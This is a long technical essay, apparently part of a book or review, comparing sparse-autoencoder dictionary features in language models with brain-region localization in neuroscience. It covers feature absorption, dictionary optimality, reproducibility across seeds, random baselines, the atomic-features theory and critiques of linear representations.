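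The argument rests on two assumptions, that anatomical borders caused much of the trouble in brain localization and that the training objective produces better ones. The first assumption is partly true. *Introducing Alternative-Based Thresholding for Defining Functional Regions of Interest in fMRI* (2017) points out that a region bounded by folds need not be uniform in function. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) notes that folds don't reliably match the microscopic anatomy either. But better borders would not have improved Gall's list of faculties. Whether the training objective produces better borders depends on what it rewards.

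### Where a feature is

An anatomist can trace a gyrus, a ridge of the folded cortex, on a dead brain without knowing what the gyrus does. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map also requires no knowledge of function, because it divides the cortex by the arrangement of its cells under a microscope. A claim that vision happens in a certain gyrus therefore combines two separate measurements, one of place and one of function. Ferrier's claim about the angular gyrus could be wrong because others could identify that gyrus without relying on his account of what it did.

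Anatomy alone cannot locate a dictionary feature. The feature consists of a direction and an encoder rule, and training computes both from the network's activations on a chosen set of texts. The same measurements therefore determine where the feature is and what it represents. The architecture fixes the feature's layer, but within that layer only its direction locates it. The number in "feature 3450" is arbitrary, because shuffling the columns of W and the entries of z in the same way leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

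Feature 3450 is no closer to feature 3451 than to any other. In a brain, a stroke destroys neighbouring areas together, and Ferrier probably misplaced vision because he also cut nearby fibres. Errors of that kind can't occur with features. Two features can be close only by having overlapping directions, which makes it harder to remove one without disturbing the other.

### A dog feature that is silent on labradors

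A small example shows how the objective shapes the features. Suppose a network represents "dog" along the first axis of a plane and "labrador" along the second. Half the inputs about dogs involve no particular breed and are at (1, 0). The other half are about labradors and are at (1, 1), since every labrador is also a dog. All other inputs are at (0, 0), and there are enough of them to keep the SAE's offset b at zero.

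One dictionary has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the network's concepts. Another has (1, 0) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Both reconstruct every input exactly, so only the sparsity penalty, which grows with total activation, can distinguish them.

| Input | Total activation, separate columns | Total activation, diagonal column |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador, (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 |
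| Average | 1.5 | 1.21 |

The penalty favours the diagonal dictionary, in which the "dog" feature does not activate on any labrador. An ordinary encoder can produce this behaviour with the rule z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which gives 1 for a plain dog and 0 for a labrador because the labrador coordinate cancels the dog coordinate.

Using a diagonal column for labradors gives a lower penalty than using separate dog and labrador columns, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. This is true however common labradors are. If they make up a fraction p of the dog inputs, the average penalty is 1 + p with separate columns and about 1 + 0.41p with the diagonal. Both schemes need the same size of dictionary, which for ten breeds is eleven entries.

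Someone who labelled the two features "dog" and "labrador" would draw false conclusions from ablating them. Ablating "dog" on a labrador input does nothing, which suggests that the network doesn't represent labradors as dogs. Ablating "labrador" removes (1, 1), including the part that means "dog".

Researchers call this *feature absorption*. A broad feature does not activate on cases that a narrower feature covers instead. In an example from David Chanin and colleagues (2024), a feature for words that start with S is inactive on the word "short", which has its own feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes a feature for numerical quantities that stops activating on dates and percentages once those have their own features. Absorption may also explain why the Arabic-script feature is inactive on "al-".

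Feature splitting replaces a broad feature entirely with narrower ones. For instance, separate features for commas, periods and question marks may replace a single feature for punctuation marks. Martin-Linares and Ling also describe composite features, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". These reduce total activation for the same geometric reason but take up more dictionary entries. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 entries separately and 100 as combinations, so we expect more composites in larger dictionaries.

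Martin-Linares and Ling trace these problems to the form of the loss. Only the reconstruction term is tied directly to the model, while the sparsity term is a proxy for the interpretable features researchers want.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives general conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, starting from the fact that no small change to such a dictionary can lower its loss. The dictionary with separate "dog" and "labrador" columns fails this test. If the labrador column tilts from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.995), a labrador input activates "labrador" at about 1.005 and "dog" at only 0.90. The total activation falls from 2 to about 1.90, and the reconstruction is still exact. Further tilting lowers the total until the column reaches the diagonal, where the activation of "dog" reaches zero and can't go lower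 because the SAE doesn't allow negative activations.

For two features A and B, each of which is sometimes inactive, Dorrell's condition comes to this:

−cos θ must lie within the range of (z_B / average z_B) − 1, taken over the inputs where A is inactive

Here θ is the angle between the two directions and z_B is the activation of B. The same condition must hold with A and B swapped, and in a larger dictionary a version of it must hold for all the angles at once.

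If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", then B is inactive whenever A is, and the expression is always 0 − 1 = −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two features must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate features for a broad concept and a narrower one inside it. If A and B are unrelated, B is sometimes inactive and sometimes strongly active while A is inactive. The range then covers everything from −1 to 1, and any angle is allowed.

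Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", also pass easily when each is absent at least half the time. Splitting and absorption both produce such categories. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one narrow feature stands for "none of the others", as the "dog" feature does in the diagonal dictionary.

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary may have one feature for it, while a larger one has separate features for digits, letters and other characters in base64, and none for base64 as a whole. Dorrell shows that the dictionary's training objective would split the concept even if the network did represent it separately, so researchers can't conclude from the missing feature that the network has no general concept of base64.

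The ban on negative activations also affects which features an SAE learns. Earlier researchers had found features in the language model Gemma 2 that were active on 10 to 50% of the data and came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell solved a one-dimensional case exactly, showing that a quantity gets one feature if it is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two opposite features otherwise. The pairs in Gemma 2 disappeared when the SAE could use negative activations, so they reflect a rule of the SAE and not two separate concepts in the model.

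Dorrell also checked the conditions on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 features, which form about 14 million ordered pairs, no pair broke the condition on English Wikipedia or the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature was active on islands and beaches in web text but on nested indentation in code. In code, it was active only when a broader indentation feature was also active, which the condition forbids.

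A gyrus has the same borders whether a person is reading English or code, but a dictionary's features are fitted to a sample of text as well as to a network. Dorrell's conditions can detect text that the dictionary doesn't fit, with little computation. Passing them is weak evidence of anything more, because they are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and Dorrell tested them only on pairs and small sets. Even an optimal dictionary would show only that training had achieved its own objective.

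### What the dictionary leaves out

A map of the gyri assigns every piece of the cortex's surface to some region, whereas a dictionary always leaves some reconstruction error. In GPT-4, even a dictionary of 16 million features left enough error that replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions made its predictions much worse.

The error may contain concepts that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and Dorrell's theory supports this for some concepts. A concept can stay in the error if it varies widely while each existing feature is inactive, because adding it to any of those features would then increase the sparsity penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction loss. With a heavier sparsity penalty, more concepts can stay in the error.

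The theory gives a different answer for a concept that occurs only inside a broader one. Suppose the dictionary has room for just one entry for all the dog inputs. With a very small penalty and the offset still at zero, the best single column is about (0.85, 0.53) rather than (1, 0), so it leans well towards "labrador". The dictionary then rebuilds a plain dog as (0.72, 0.45), with a "labrador" component of nearly half. The error on that input, (0.28, −0.45), only corrects the mixture the dictionary introduced and doesn't represent a missing concept. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary must mix the two concepts in this way, even if the network keeps their directions at right angles.

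A feature labelled "dog" may therefore contain some "labrador", and steering with it would add both. Dorrell's theory shows what can remain in the error but doesn't measure how much of a real model's error is of each kind.

An SAE could use many features to represent one curved concept. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) consider concepts that a network represents as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. They trained SAEs on points spread around a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, one per feature. Each added feature lowered the loss slightly, and these gains could continue for dozens of features before running out.

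Those extra features may leave fewer for rarer concepts. Suppose a circular concept occurs on one token in ten, and dividing it more finely reduces the loss by 0.001 each time. The average reduction is 0.0001 per token. Representing a concept that occurs on one token in a million might reduce the loss by 0.9 each time, but that averages only 0.0000009 per token. The training objective therefore favours dividing the circle further, which reduces the average loss by more than a hundred times as much. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts, because most of the other features were used for a single curved concept.

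They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which may be more realistic, their SAEs soon stopped dividing the shape. Still, the possibility makes it harder to infer from a missing feature that the network lacks the concept, because using the dictionary entry for something else may have reduced the training loss more.

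### Larger dictionaries and other objectives

There is no natural point at which to stop adding entries to a dictionary. Whenever two features are active on one input, a single feature pointing at that input could reconstruct it with less total activation. Dorrell shows that, with enough entries, there is an optimal dictionary with one entry for each data point. Such a dictionary resembles the imaginary table of answers that Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to rule out.

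Real data may need fewer entries. One entry can represent all the points that lie in the same direction from the offset, and points very close to the offset need none. When Dorrell trained a 30-entry dictionary on cross-shaped data, it used only four entries, one for each arm. But a language model's activations are unlikely to fall on a few straight lines, so in practice researchers determine how finely the dictionary divides activations when they choose its size. Martin-Linares and Ling report that larger SAEs consistently reconstruct activations better, but that their performance on other tasks often levels off or gets worse.

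Researchers can also change the objective. A *Matryoshka SAE* contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including the smaller ones. Each is trained to reconstruct the activations using only its own entries. If "dog" is in the smallest dictionary and "labrador" isn't, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction gets worse when "dog" doesn't activate on labradors. In benchmark tests on Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, and their reconstructions were competitive.

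Martin-Linares and Ling also use the model's own predictions to select features. They train a Matryoshka SAE, score its broadest features by how strongly they affect next-token prediction, and start the next round of training from the encoder directions of the highest-scoring ones. After seven rounds, with about 65,000 features available, they kept a core of 197 that had been selected in both of the last two rounds.

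These improvements show that absorption isn't inevitable. They are also evidence against the idea that training a dictionary simply reveals a network's natural parts, because the same activations yield different features under different objectives, and people choose the objective. A training objective avoids the arbitrary borders of the cortical folds, but it favors features that give short descriptions of the activations, and the network may not be organized around such features.

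### The dispute over functional localizers

Neuroscientists have long defined some brain regions by activity, which makes the contrast between dictionary features and brain regions less sharp. To find a person's *fusiform face area*, a patch on the underside of the brain, researchers use a functional localizer, which compares the person's responses to faces and to other objects. They select the patch that responds more strongly to faces, then measure its responses in the main experiment.

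In *A critique of functional localisers*, published in *NeuroImage*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued that separate localizer scans can be unnecessary and can bias the description of how functions map onto anatomy. Saxe and colleagues defended the scans in the same journal that year by comparing brain regions to the Gulf Stream. The place where the current leaves the American coast can shift by up to a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers find it by measuring the water's temperature instead of sailing to a fixed longitude and latitude. The location of the face area also varies from person to person. When researchers located it from a group average, its measured preference for faces was weaker than when they located it in each person, because the averaged region included some neighbouring tissue.

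Saxe and colleagues were equally concerned about circular evidence. A researcher might search a region for the spot that best shows a predicted difference, then present that spot's response as confirmation. Any noise that made the spot stand out in the search also exaggerates the result. They recommend choosing the spot with one set of data and testing it with another.

One example is a brain region that responds more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. The experiment that showed this located the region but left its function open. In a second experiment, researchers showed furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture alone, rearranged. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so the layout of the space seemed to matter, not the number of objects.

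Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, objected that a localizer can reveal only the "functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels" (voxels are the small cubes that make up a brain scan), and called this an "inherent tautology". Other areas may respond to faces just as selectively, and a researcher who measures only one region will miss them. Two people may use anatomically different regions for the same task, and a localizer that treats both as the same region will hide this. A region's selectivity may also change with the task, which a separate localizer scan can't show. Friston and Henson recommended building the localizing contrast into the main experiment and analysing the whole brain.

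They also predicted that regions defined in this way would disappear from brain imaging, but *Causal mechanisms of individual differences in hemispheric lateralization* (2026) still defines face areas separately for each person, although it restricts the search to boxes around their usual anatomical positions. The regions aren't perfectly stable. In *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009) tested 45 volunteers and found that how well the regions from different scans overlapped depended on the threshold for including a voxel.

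The charge of tautology applies only partly to dictionary features. A contrast between faces and objects guarantees that the selected voxels prefer faces, at least in that scan. SAE training involves no such contrast, so finding that one feature responded to Arabic script was a discovery. But the face area has a physical position that researchers can return to with a new task and a different kind of measurement, whereas a feature has no location apart from the activations that define it.

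Saxe and colleagues' remedy applies well to dictionary features. Researchers can choose a feature's label using one set of texts and test it on others, as Bricken and colleagues did with their automated labels. Friston and Henson's worry about overlooked regions is also easier to address, because a researcher can search every feature in a dictionary for a response to Arabic. Researchers can also vary the kind of text, much as they would vary the task in a brain study, and Dorrell's islands-and-beaches feature shows why this is worth doing.

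### Dictionary learning on brains

Some neuroscientists don't choose a contrast either, and let an objective find the units. Dadi, Varoquaux and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grain atlases of functional modes for fMRI analysis*, trained dictionaries on about three million brain images from 27 studies. They describe each image, with around 200,000 voxels, as a weighted sum of patterns called modes:

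x ≈ Dα

This equation has the same form as the SAE equation without the offset. The columns of D are the modes, and α lists how strongly each contributes to the image. The dictionaries come in sizes of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 modes, because the best size often depends on how researchers plan to use them.

Dadi and colleagues' objective differs from an SAE's in what it makes sparse. It penalizes modes that spread over many voxels, so each mode covers only a few areas of the brain, but any number of modes can contribute to one image. An SAE feature's direction may involve every neuron in a layer, but only a few features can be active on one token. Both methods produce units that didn't exist before training, but they reflect different ideas of what makes a description simple.

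Dadi and colleagues derived each mode from brain activity but named it after the anatomical structure it overlapped most in existing atlases. When the overlap was weak, a trained neuroanatomist looked for a suitable name in reference books. The name gives the mode's location and leaves its function as an open question for later experiments. Interpretability researchers have no location to name a feature after, and name it for its function from the start.

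Other brain studies have problems similar to those of SAEs. *Sparse coding reveals greater functional connectivity in female brains* (2017) learned a dictionary from scans of 18 people watching films. Several entries matched known networks, but others merged two, such as the auditory and visual networks. The maps were broadly similar across three dictionary sizes and three sparsity penalties, but they became coarse and noisy when both settings were low. *Group-wise sparse coding for the discovery of functional connectivity-based biomarkers* (2026) applied a similar method to autism and found components that closely resemble known networks. It does not propose them as a replacement for established atlases.

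In *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* (2015), Norman-Haignere and colleagues described each voxel's responses to 165 everyday sounds as a mixture of a few shared response patterns learned from the data. Six patterns accounted for more than 80% of the noise-corrected variation in the voxels' responses, according to *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (2018). One pattern was selective for speech and another for music. Music selectivity was weak in the raw voxels, and the researchers could detect it only after separating the mixtures. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script feature that no single neuron matched.

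*Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* (2021) explains that the method looks for patterns whose weights across voxels are as unlike a bell curve as possible, because mixing independent quantities tends to make their distribution look more like one. This objective differs from both of the sparse ones above. Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2022) checked the results with a different measurement, using electrodes inside the skull. They again found patterns selective for speech and for music, along with a new one that responded almost only to music with singing.

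Researchers still dispute how these patterns relate to anatomy. The 2015 study found that selectivity for speech and for music was concentrated in different parts of the auditory cortex. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* (2024) recorded from patients and found no anatomical region that was consistently selective for either. One region in the left temporal lobe responded more to music in slow brain rhythms and more to speech in fast ones. A learned pattern can be selective even if every region it passes through responds to both kinds of sound, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can disagree about this only because the patterns have a physical location that others can examine.

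The strongest support for sparse units also comes from neuroscience. *Simple cells* are neurons in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to bars or edges at a particular position, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether a preference for sparse descriptions could explain these responses. They cut patches 16 pixels square from ten photographs of natural scenery and trained 192 patterns to rebuild each patch with as few active patterns as possible. Their loss, like an SAE's, had one term for reconstruction error and another for sparsity.

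Most of the learned patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales, much like the preferred images of simple cells. The match was good but not exact. The patterns averaged 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells, and responded to a 1.1-octave range of scales, compared with about 1.5 octaves. Three different sparsity penalties gave similar results. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their method did not explain some other properties of simple cells, such as a preference for one direction of motion, or the more complex responses of later visual areas.

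Olshausen and Field's result is persuasive because they trained on photographs and then compared the learned patterns with cells that other researchers had recorded. The training used no brain data, so the similarity needed an explanation. An SAE trains on the network's own activations, and there is no separately recorded set of true features to compare it with. Their result therefore shows that a sparse objective can find the units of a real system, but not that it has done so in a language model.

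Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used features from Gemma 2 2B to predict the brain responses of eight people who heard 200 sentences. Matryoshka features predicted the responses about as well as the model's full activations, using an average of 18 features per voxel. The regressions often selected the same features for different people. One feature, labelled "Scenery", helped predict 156 of 160 voxels that earlier work had linked to abstract meanings. The broad features predicted the responses better than the narrow ones.

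This suggests that the broad features capture distinctions that matter in both people and the model. But it is weaker evidence about units than the match with simple cells, because the full activations, which aren't divided into features, predicted brain activity equally well.

### A shared anatomy

Anatomy also helps people interpret brains, though defenders of the argument from training treat it as a handicap, because human brains share largely the same plan. Saxe and colleagues point out that the first visual area lies along the same groove in everyone, even though its exact coordinates vary. Broca could look for damage to the third frontal convolution in his second patient because both men had that convolution. The 2026 study of face areas could draw its search boxes in advance for the same reason.

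Two language models with the same architecture have corresponding layers, but their individual neurons don't correspond. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so training doesn't favor either position for a given function. Researchers can refer to InceptionV1's car-detecting neuron by number, but that number doesn't help them find a car detector in a network trained from a different random start. To compare features across models, or across dictionaries for one model, they have to match them by their directions, activations or effects. Friston and Henson's objection therefore applies more strongly here than it did to brains, because two features that are active on the same texts may do different things in their networks, and there is no anatomy to reveal the difference.

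Anatomy provides evidence that a brain region is real. A face localizer doesn't specify where face-responsive areas should be, so when it finds them in roughly the same place in different people, the method alone can't explain the agreement. A dictionary feature has no anatomical position to check in this way. Equally independent evidence that the feature is real has to come from something the training objective left out, such as the feature's effect on the model's predictions.

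## Whether dictionaries recover units the network already has

A dictionary feature can be genuine in the sense that researchers find it again whenever they train a new dictionary on the same network, or in the sense that the network computes with it. A method can be perfectly reliable and still find nothing that the network uses. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It gives the same result every time it is run on the same activations, but the network need not compute with those directions. Conversely, a network may have definite units that an SAE finds on one training run and misses on the next.

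Researchers disagree about whether networks have natural units that exist whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. Sceptics point to how much dictionaries change from one training run to another. Defenders have a theory that predicts which features should persist across runs. Others think the neurons themselves are the natural units and want to go back to studying them.

### New seeds and larger dictionaries

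SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in that seed. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

In *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, also from 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary. Adding some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one, so the smaller one was incomplete. The larger dictionary's features weren't basic units, since many features split further when the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

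Neither result shows that natural units don't exist. Suppose a network has a million genuine units, all equally useful for reconstruction, and each dictionary has room for 100,000 of them, chosen at random. Two dictionaries would share only about 10% of their features, even though all of those features were genuine. Low agreement between seeds is therefore as consistent with genuine units as with arbitrary features. But it does rule out treating a single dictionary as a complete list of a network's parts.

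Individual features can also vary within a reproducible subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues described in 2026. For example, two dictionaries could each use two directions to cover the same plane, with one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other, so that they have no direction in common. The plane would then be a better candidate for a natural unit than any one direction, and a label for a single direction would describe an arbitrary result of training.

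### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so that both settings matched how the data was made.

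When every feature was equally common, TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. These three designs still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data (the *explained variance*), which would normally look like a reasonable fit.

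In a more realistic test, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct most of the data while missing most of the features.

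These artificial data were built with natural units, so the experiment shows that SAEs can miss units that exist, but it doesn't test whether language models have any. The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas we would expect features in a real network to be correlated. Korznikov and colleagues think correlations would only make recovery harder.

Their other experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared trained dictionaries with three kinds of partly random ones. In the first, the feature directions were fixed at random values and only the encoder was trained. In the second, the encoder's directions were fixed at random values and the feature directions could change. In the third, the feature directions could also change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives the results for one layer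 and one SAE design, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test uses the one feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.50. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. Automated descriptions also fitted the features with near-random directions (0.88 accuracy) almost as well as the fully trained ones (0.90).

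On each test, the best of the partly random dictionaries comes close to the trained one, but none matches it on all three. Across other layers, designs and a second model, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore improves the dictionaries, although the usual scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

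The dictionary with near-random directions can also learn a good deal about genuine features. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a genuine feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The constraint does rule out a close match with a genuine feature, as Korznikov and colleagues prove.

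A stricter control is a dictionary whose directions are completely fixed. It did well at detecting concepts but badly at editing facts, which suggests that the detection test is the weaker evidence. Each dictionary has 73,728 features, and with so many, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

### Structure that comes from the text

In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The resulting features were rated about as interpretable by an automated scorer as those from trained models. The random models had learned nothing about language, so these features can't be concepts acquired in training.

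Dictionary features can come from the text rather than from units the network already has. Even an untrained network assigns each token its own vector, and its later activations depend on which tokens went in. Any given word is absent from most texts, so a dictionary can describe these activations with a few active features, some of which will correspond to words or groups of related words. A researcher could correctly label one of these features "dog" because it is active on text about dogs, but the label would describe the text, and the untrained network would not use the feature.

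Features might mirror the text in a trained network too. Suppose a network represents 1,000 animals by combining 50 attributes, such as size and fierceness. One later component reads the size attribute to judge whether an animal fits through a door, and another responds to the combination of attributes for elephants. A dictionary with one entry per animal needs only one active entry on most texts that mention animals, while a dictionary of attributes may need dozens. A sparse objective therefore favours the dictionary of animals. The network computes with size, but that dictionary has no entry for it because size is spread over all 1,000 entries.

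Every seed might produce the same 1,000 animals in this example's dictionary, because texts mention animals one or two at a time. Reproducibility would then be evidence about how people write. Similarly, the activity of Jonas and Kording's brightness-tracking transistors reliably followed the picture on the screen without producing its brightness.

Researchers can test whether a network computes with a feature by intervening on the feature, examining the weights that act on its direction, or checking whether a dictionary fitted to an untrained network contains the same feature.

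### The atomic theory

The most developed case for natural units is a theory from October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a model builds every vector it produces from a fixed list of directions:

f(x) = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here f(x) is the model's vector for the text x. Each a is a direction, or *atom*, and each z is the non-negative strength of that atom. There may be far more atoms than the vector has dimensions, but at most K of them are active on any one text.

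Peng and colleagues prove that if such a list exists and its atoms occur in a rich enough variety of combinations, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every vector exactly with at most K active entries. Under the same conditions, no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K, and a smaller dictionary can do so only by using at least twice as many active entries on some text. On this view, the Einstein feature that broke into parts would not have been an atom.

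Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and their reconstructions are only approximate. The *recovery principle* covers this case. It holds that as dictionaries get larger, they recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the commonest. With the atoms numbered from commonest to rarest, a dictionary with m entries recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where pᵢ is the fraction of texts on which atom i is active and C is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary. The proof also requires that the dictionary come within a constant factor of the best possible reconstruction, that it allow the right number of active entries, and that no two atoms always occur together.

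Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and wants a small vocabulary to describe the view. Coining "sidewalktree" saves a word at first. But when the person first sees a tree on its own, they need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, and the vocabulary is then no smaller than one with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". Most concepts sometimes appear apart, which favors giving each its own word, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

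If the theory is right, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. A large enough dictionary should also contain both a broad feature and the narrower ones inside it, even if the broad one disappeared at intermediate sizes.

To test these predictions, the team trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the features in the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the team instead matched features by the texts on which they were active, the figures were 60% and 66%. As predicted, common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

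For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a match in any other collection's dictionary. Principal components had a match in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%. The low rate for principal components shows that the collections weren't so alike that any method would have found the same directions. The collections did overlap, however, because the largest contained the other four.

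In the test of the third prediction, a dictionary with 512 entries had a broad feature for the initial letter "a", which was active on 96% of the test items beginning with "ab". With 2,048 entries, the closest match was active on only 24% of them, because a narrower "ab" feature had taken over. With 131,072 entries, a broad feature was active on 95% of them, alongside the narrower one. However, the largest dictionaries were allowed 128 active features per text and the small ones only 32. When the small dictionaries were given the same allowance, the dip disappeared. Much feature splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features.

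This is consistent with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't have separate features for "dog" and "labrador", because the two results concern different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes total activation, while Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features and don't penalize their strength. With a limit of two active features, separate "dog" and "labrador" columns reconstruct a labrador as well as the diagonal column does. They do better if "labrador" is sometimes stronger than "dog", as the theory assumes, because the diagonal dictionary would then need a negative activation. So whether a network's dictionary contains a general concept of dogs can depend on how its makers enforced sparsity.

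### How far the theory reaches

A match rate of about 70% is much higher than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds, but the two figures measure different things. Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small dictionary in larger ones, and small dictionaries contain mostly common features. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries, which contain many rare features that the theory doesn't predict will recur. A similarity threshold of 0.7 is also fairly generous, since it counts directions about 45 degrees apart as a match.

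The theorem guarantees much less than the experiments found. If each atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank and C is 1, it guarantees that a dictionary with 4,096 entries will recover only about 64 atoms. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and expect that stronger guarantees are possible. For now, the theory predicts that some features will persist, but not that 70% will.

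These results partly answer the challenge from random baselines, because features that recur across sizes and datasets have been learned. Near-random dictionaries can do well at detecting concepts and editing facts, but they should fail a test of stability. Suppose the directions in two dictionaries must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with independent random starting points. Even if both dictionaries contain a column that points as far as the constraint allows towards the same genuine feature, the two columns will have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is too low to count as a match.

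Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 features that matched between the largest dictionaries of their two models, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. They suggest that any efficient sparse description will tend to use the same concepts. But they trained both dictionaries on the same texts, which could also explain the agreement if the features reflect what the texts are about.

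Their choice of models also limits the results. Both were *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare texts by meaning. That vector is the model's output, so no later layer uses it. The experiments can therefore show that features are found reliably, but not that a network computes with them. Peng and colleagues suggest a natural next test on the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer of a language model uses and adds to.

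Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the assumption that a direction stands for one concept. If so, adding more of a direction should strengthen its concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts. Hewitt trained a steering vector that pushed a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but steered towards an unrelated one when added together.

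Hewitt searched for these vectors with an optimizer, so one might object that they may be nothing like the directions a model normally uses. He sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural" precisely. He accepts that some directions may behave as the hypothesis says.

Hewitt's experiments are stronger evidence against steering than against the atomic theory, because Peng and colleagues make an assumption about the vectors a model produces on real texts, whereas Hewitt shows how later layers respond to vectors that someone adds. Grant and colleagues found that such additions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. But if the same direction can have four effects at four strengths, even a perfectly stable feature may not have a single role in the network's computation, and a label based on one strength may be wrong at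 another.

### The return to neurons

Dictionary learning became popular because neurons seemed impossible to label. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on them too soon.

In an MLP layer, the neuron axes matter to the computation in a way that arbitrary directions don't. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the result depends on which axes it uses. If that function is ReLU, neuron values of 1 and −1 become 1 and 0. If the network had used axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same point would have had the coordinates 0 and 1.41, and ReLU would have left it unchanged. The residual stream has no axes that matter in this way.

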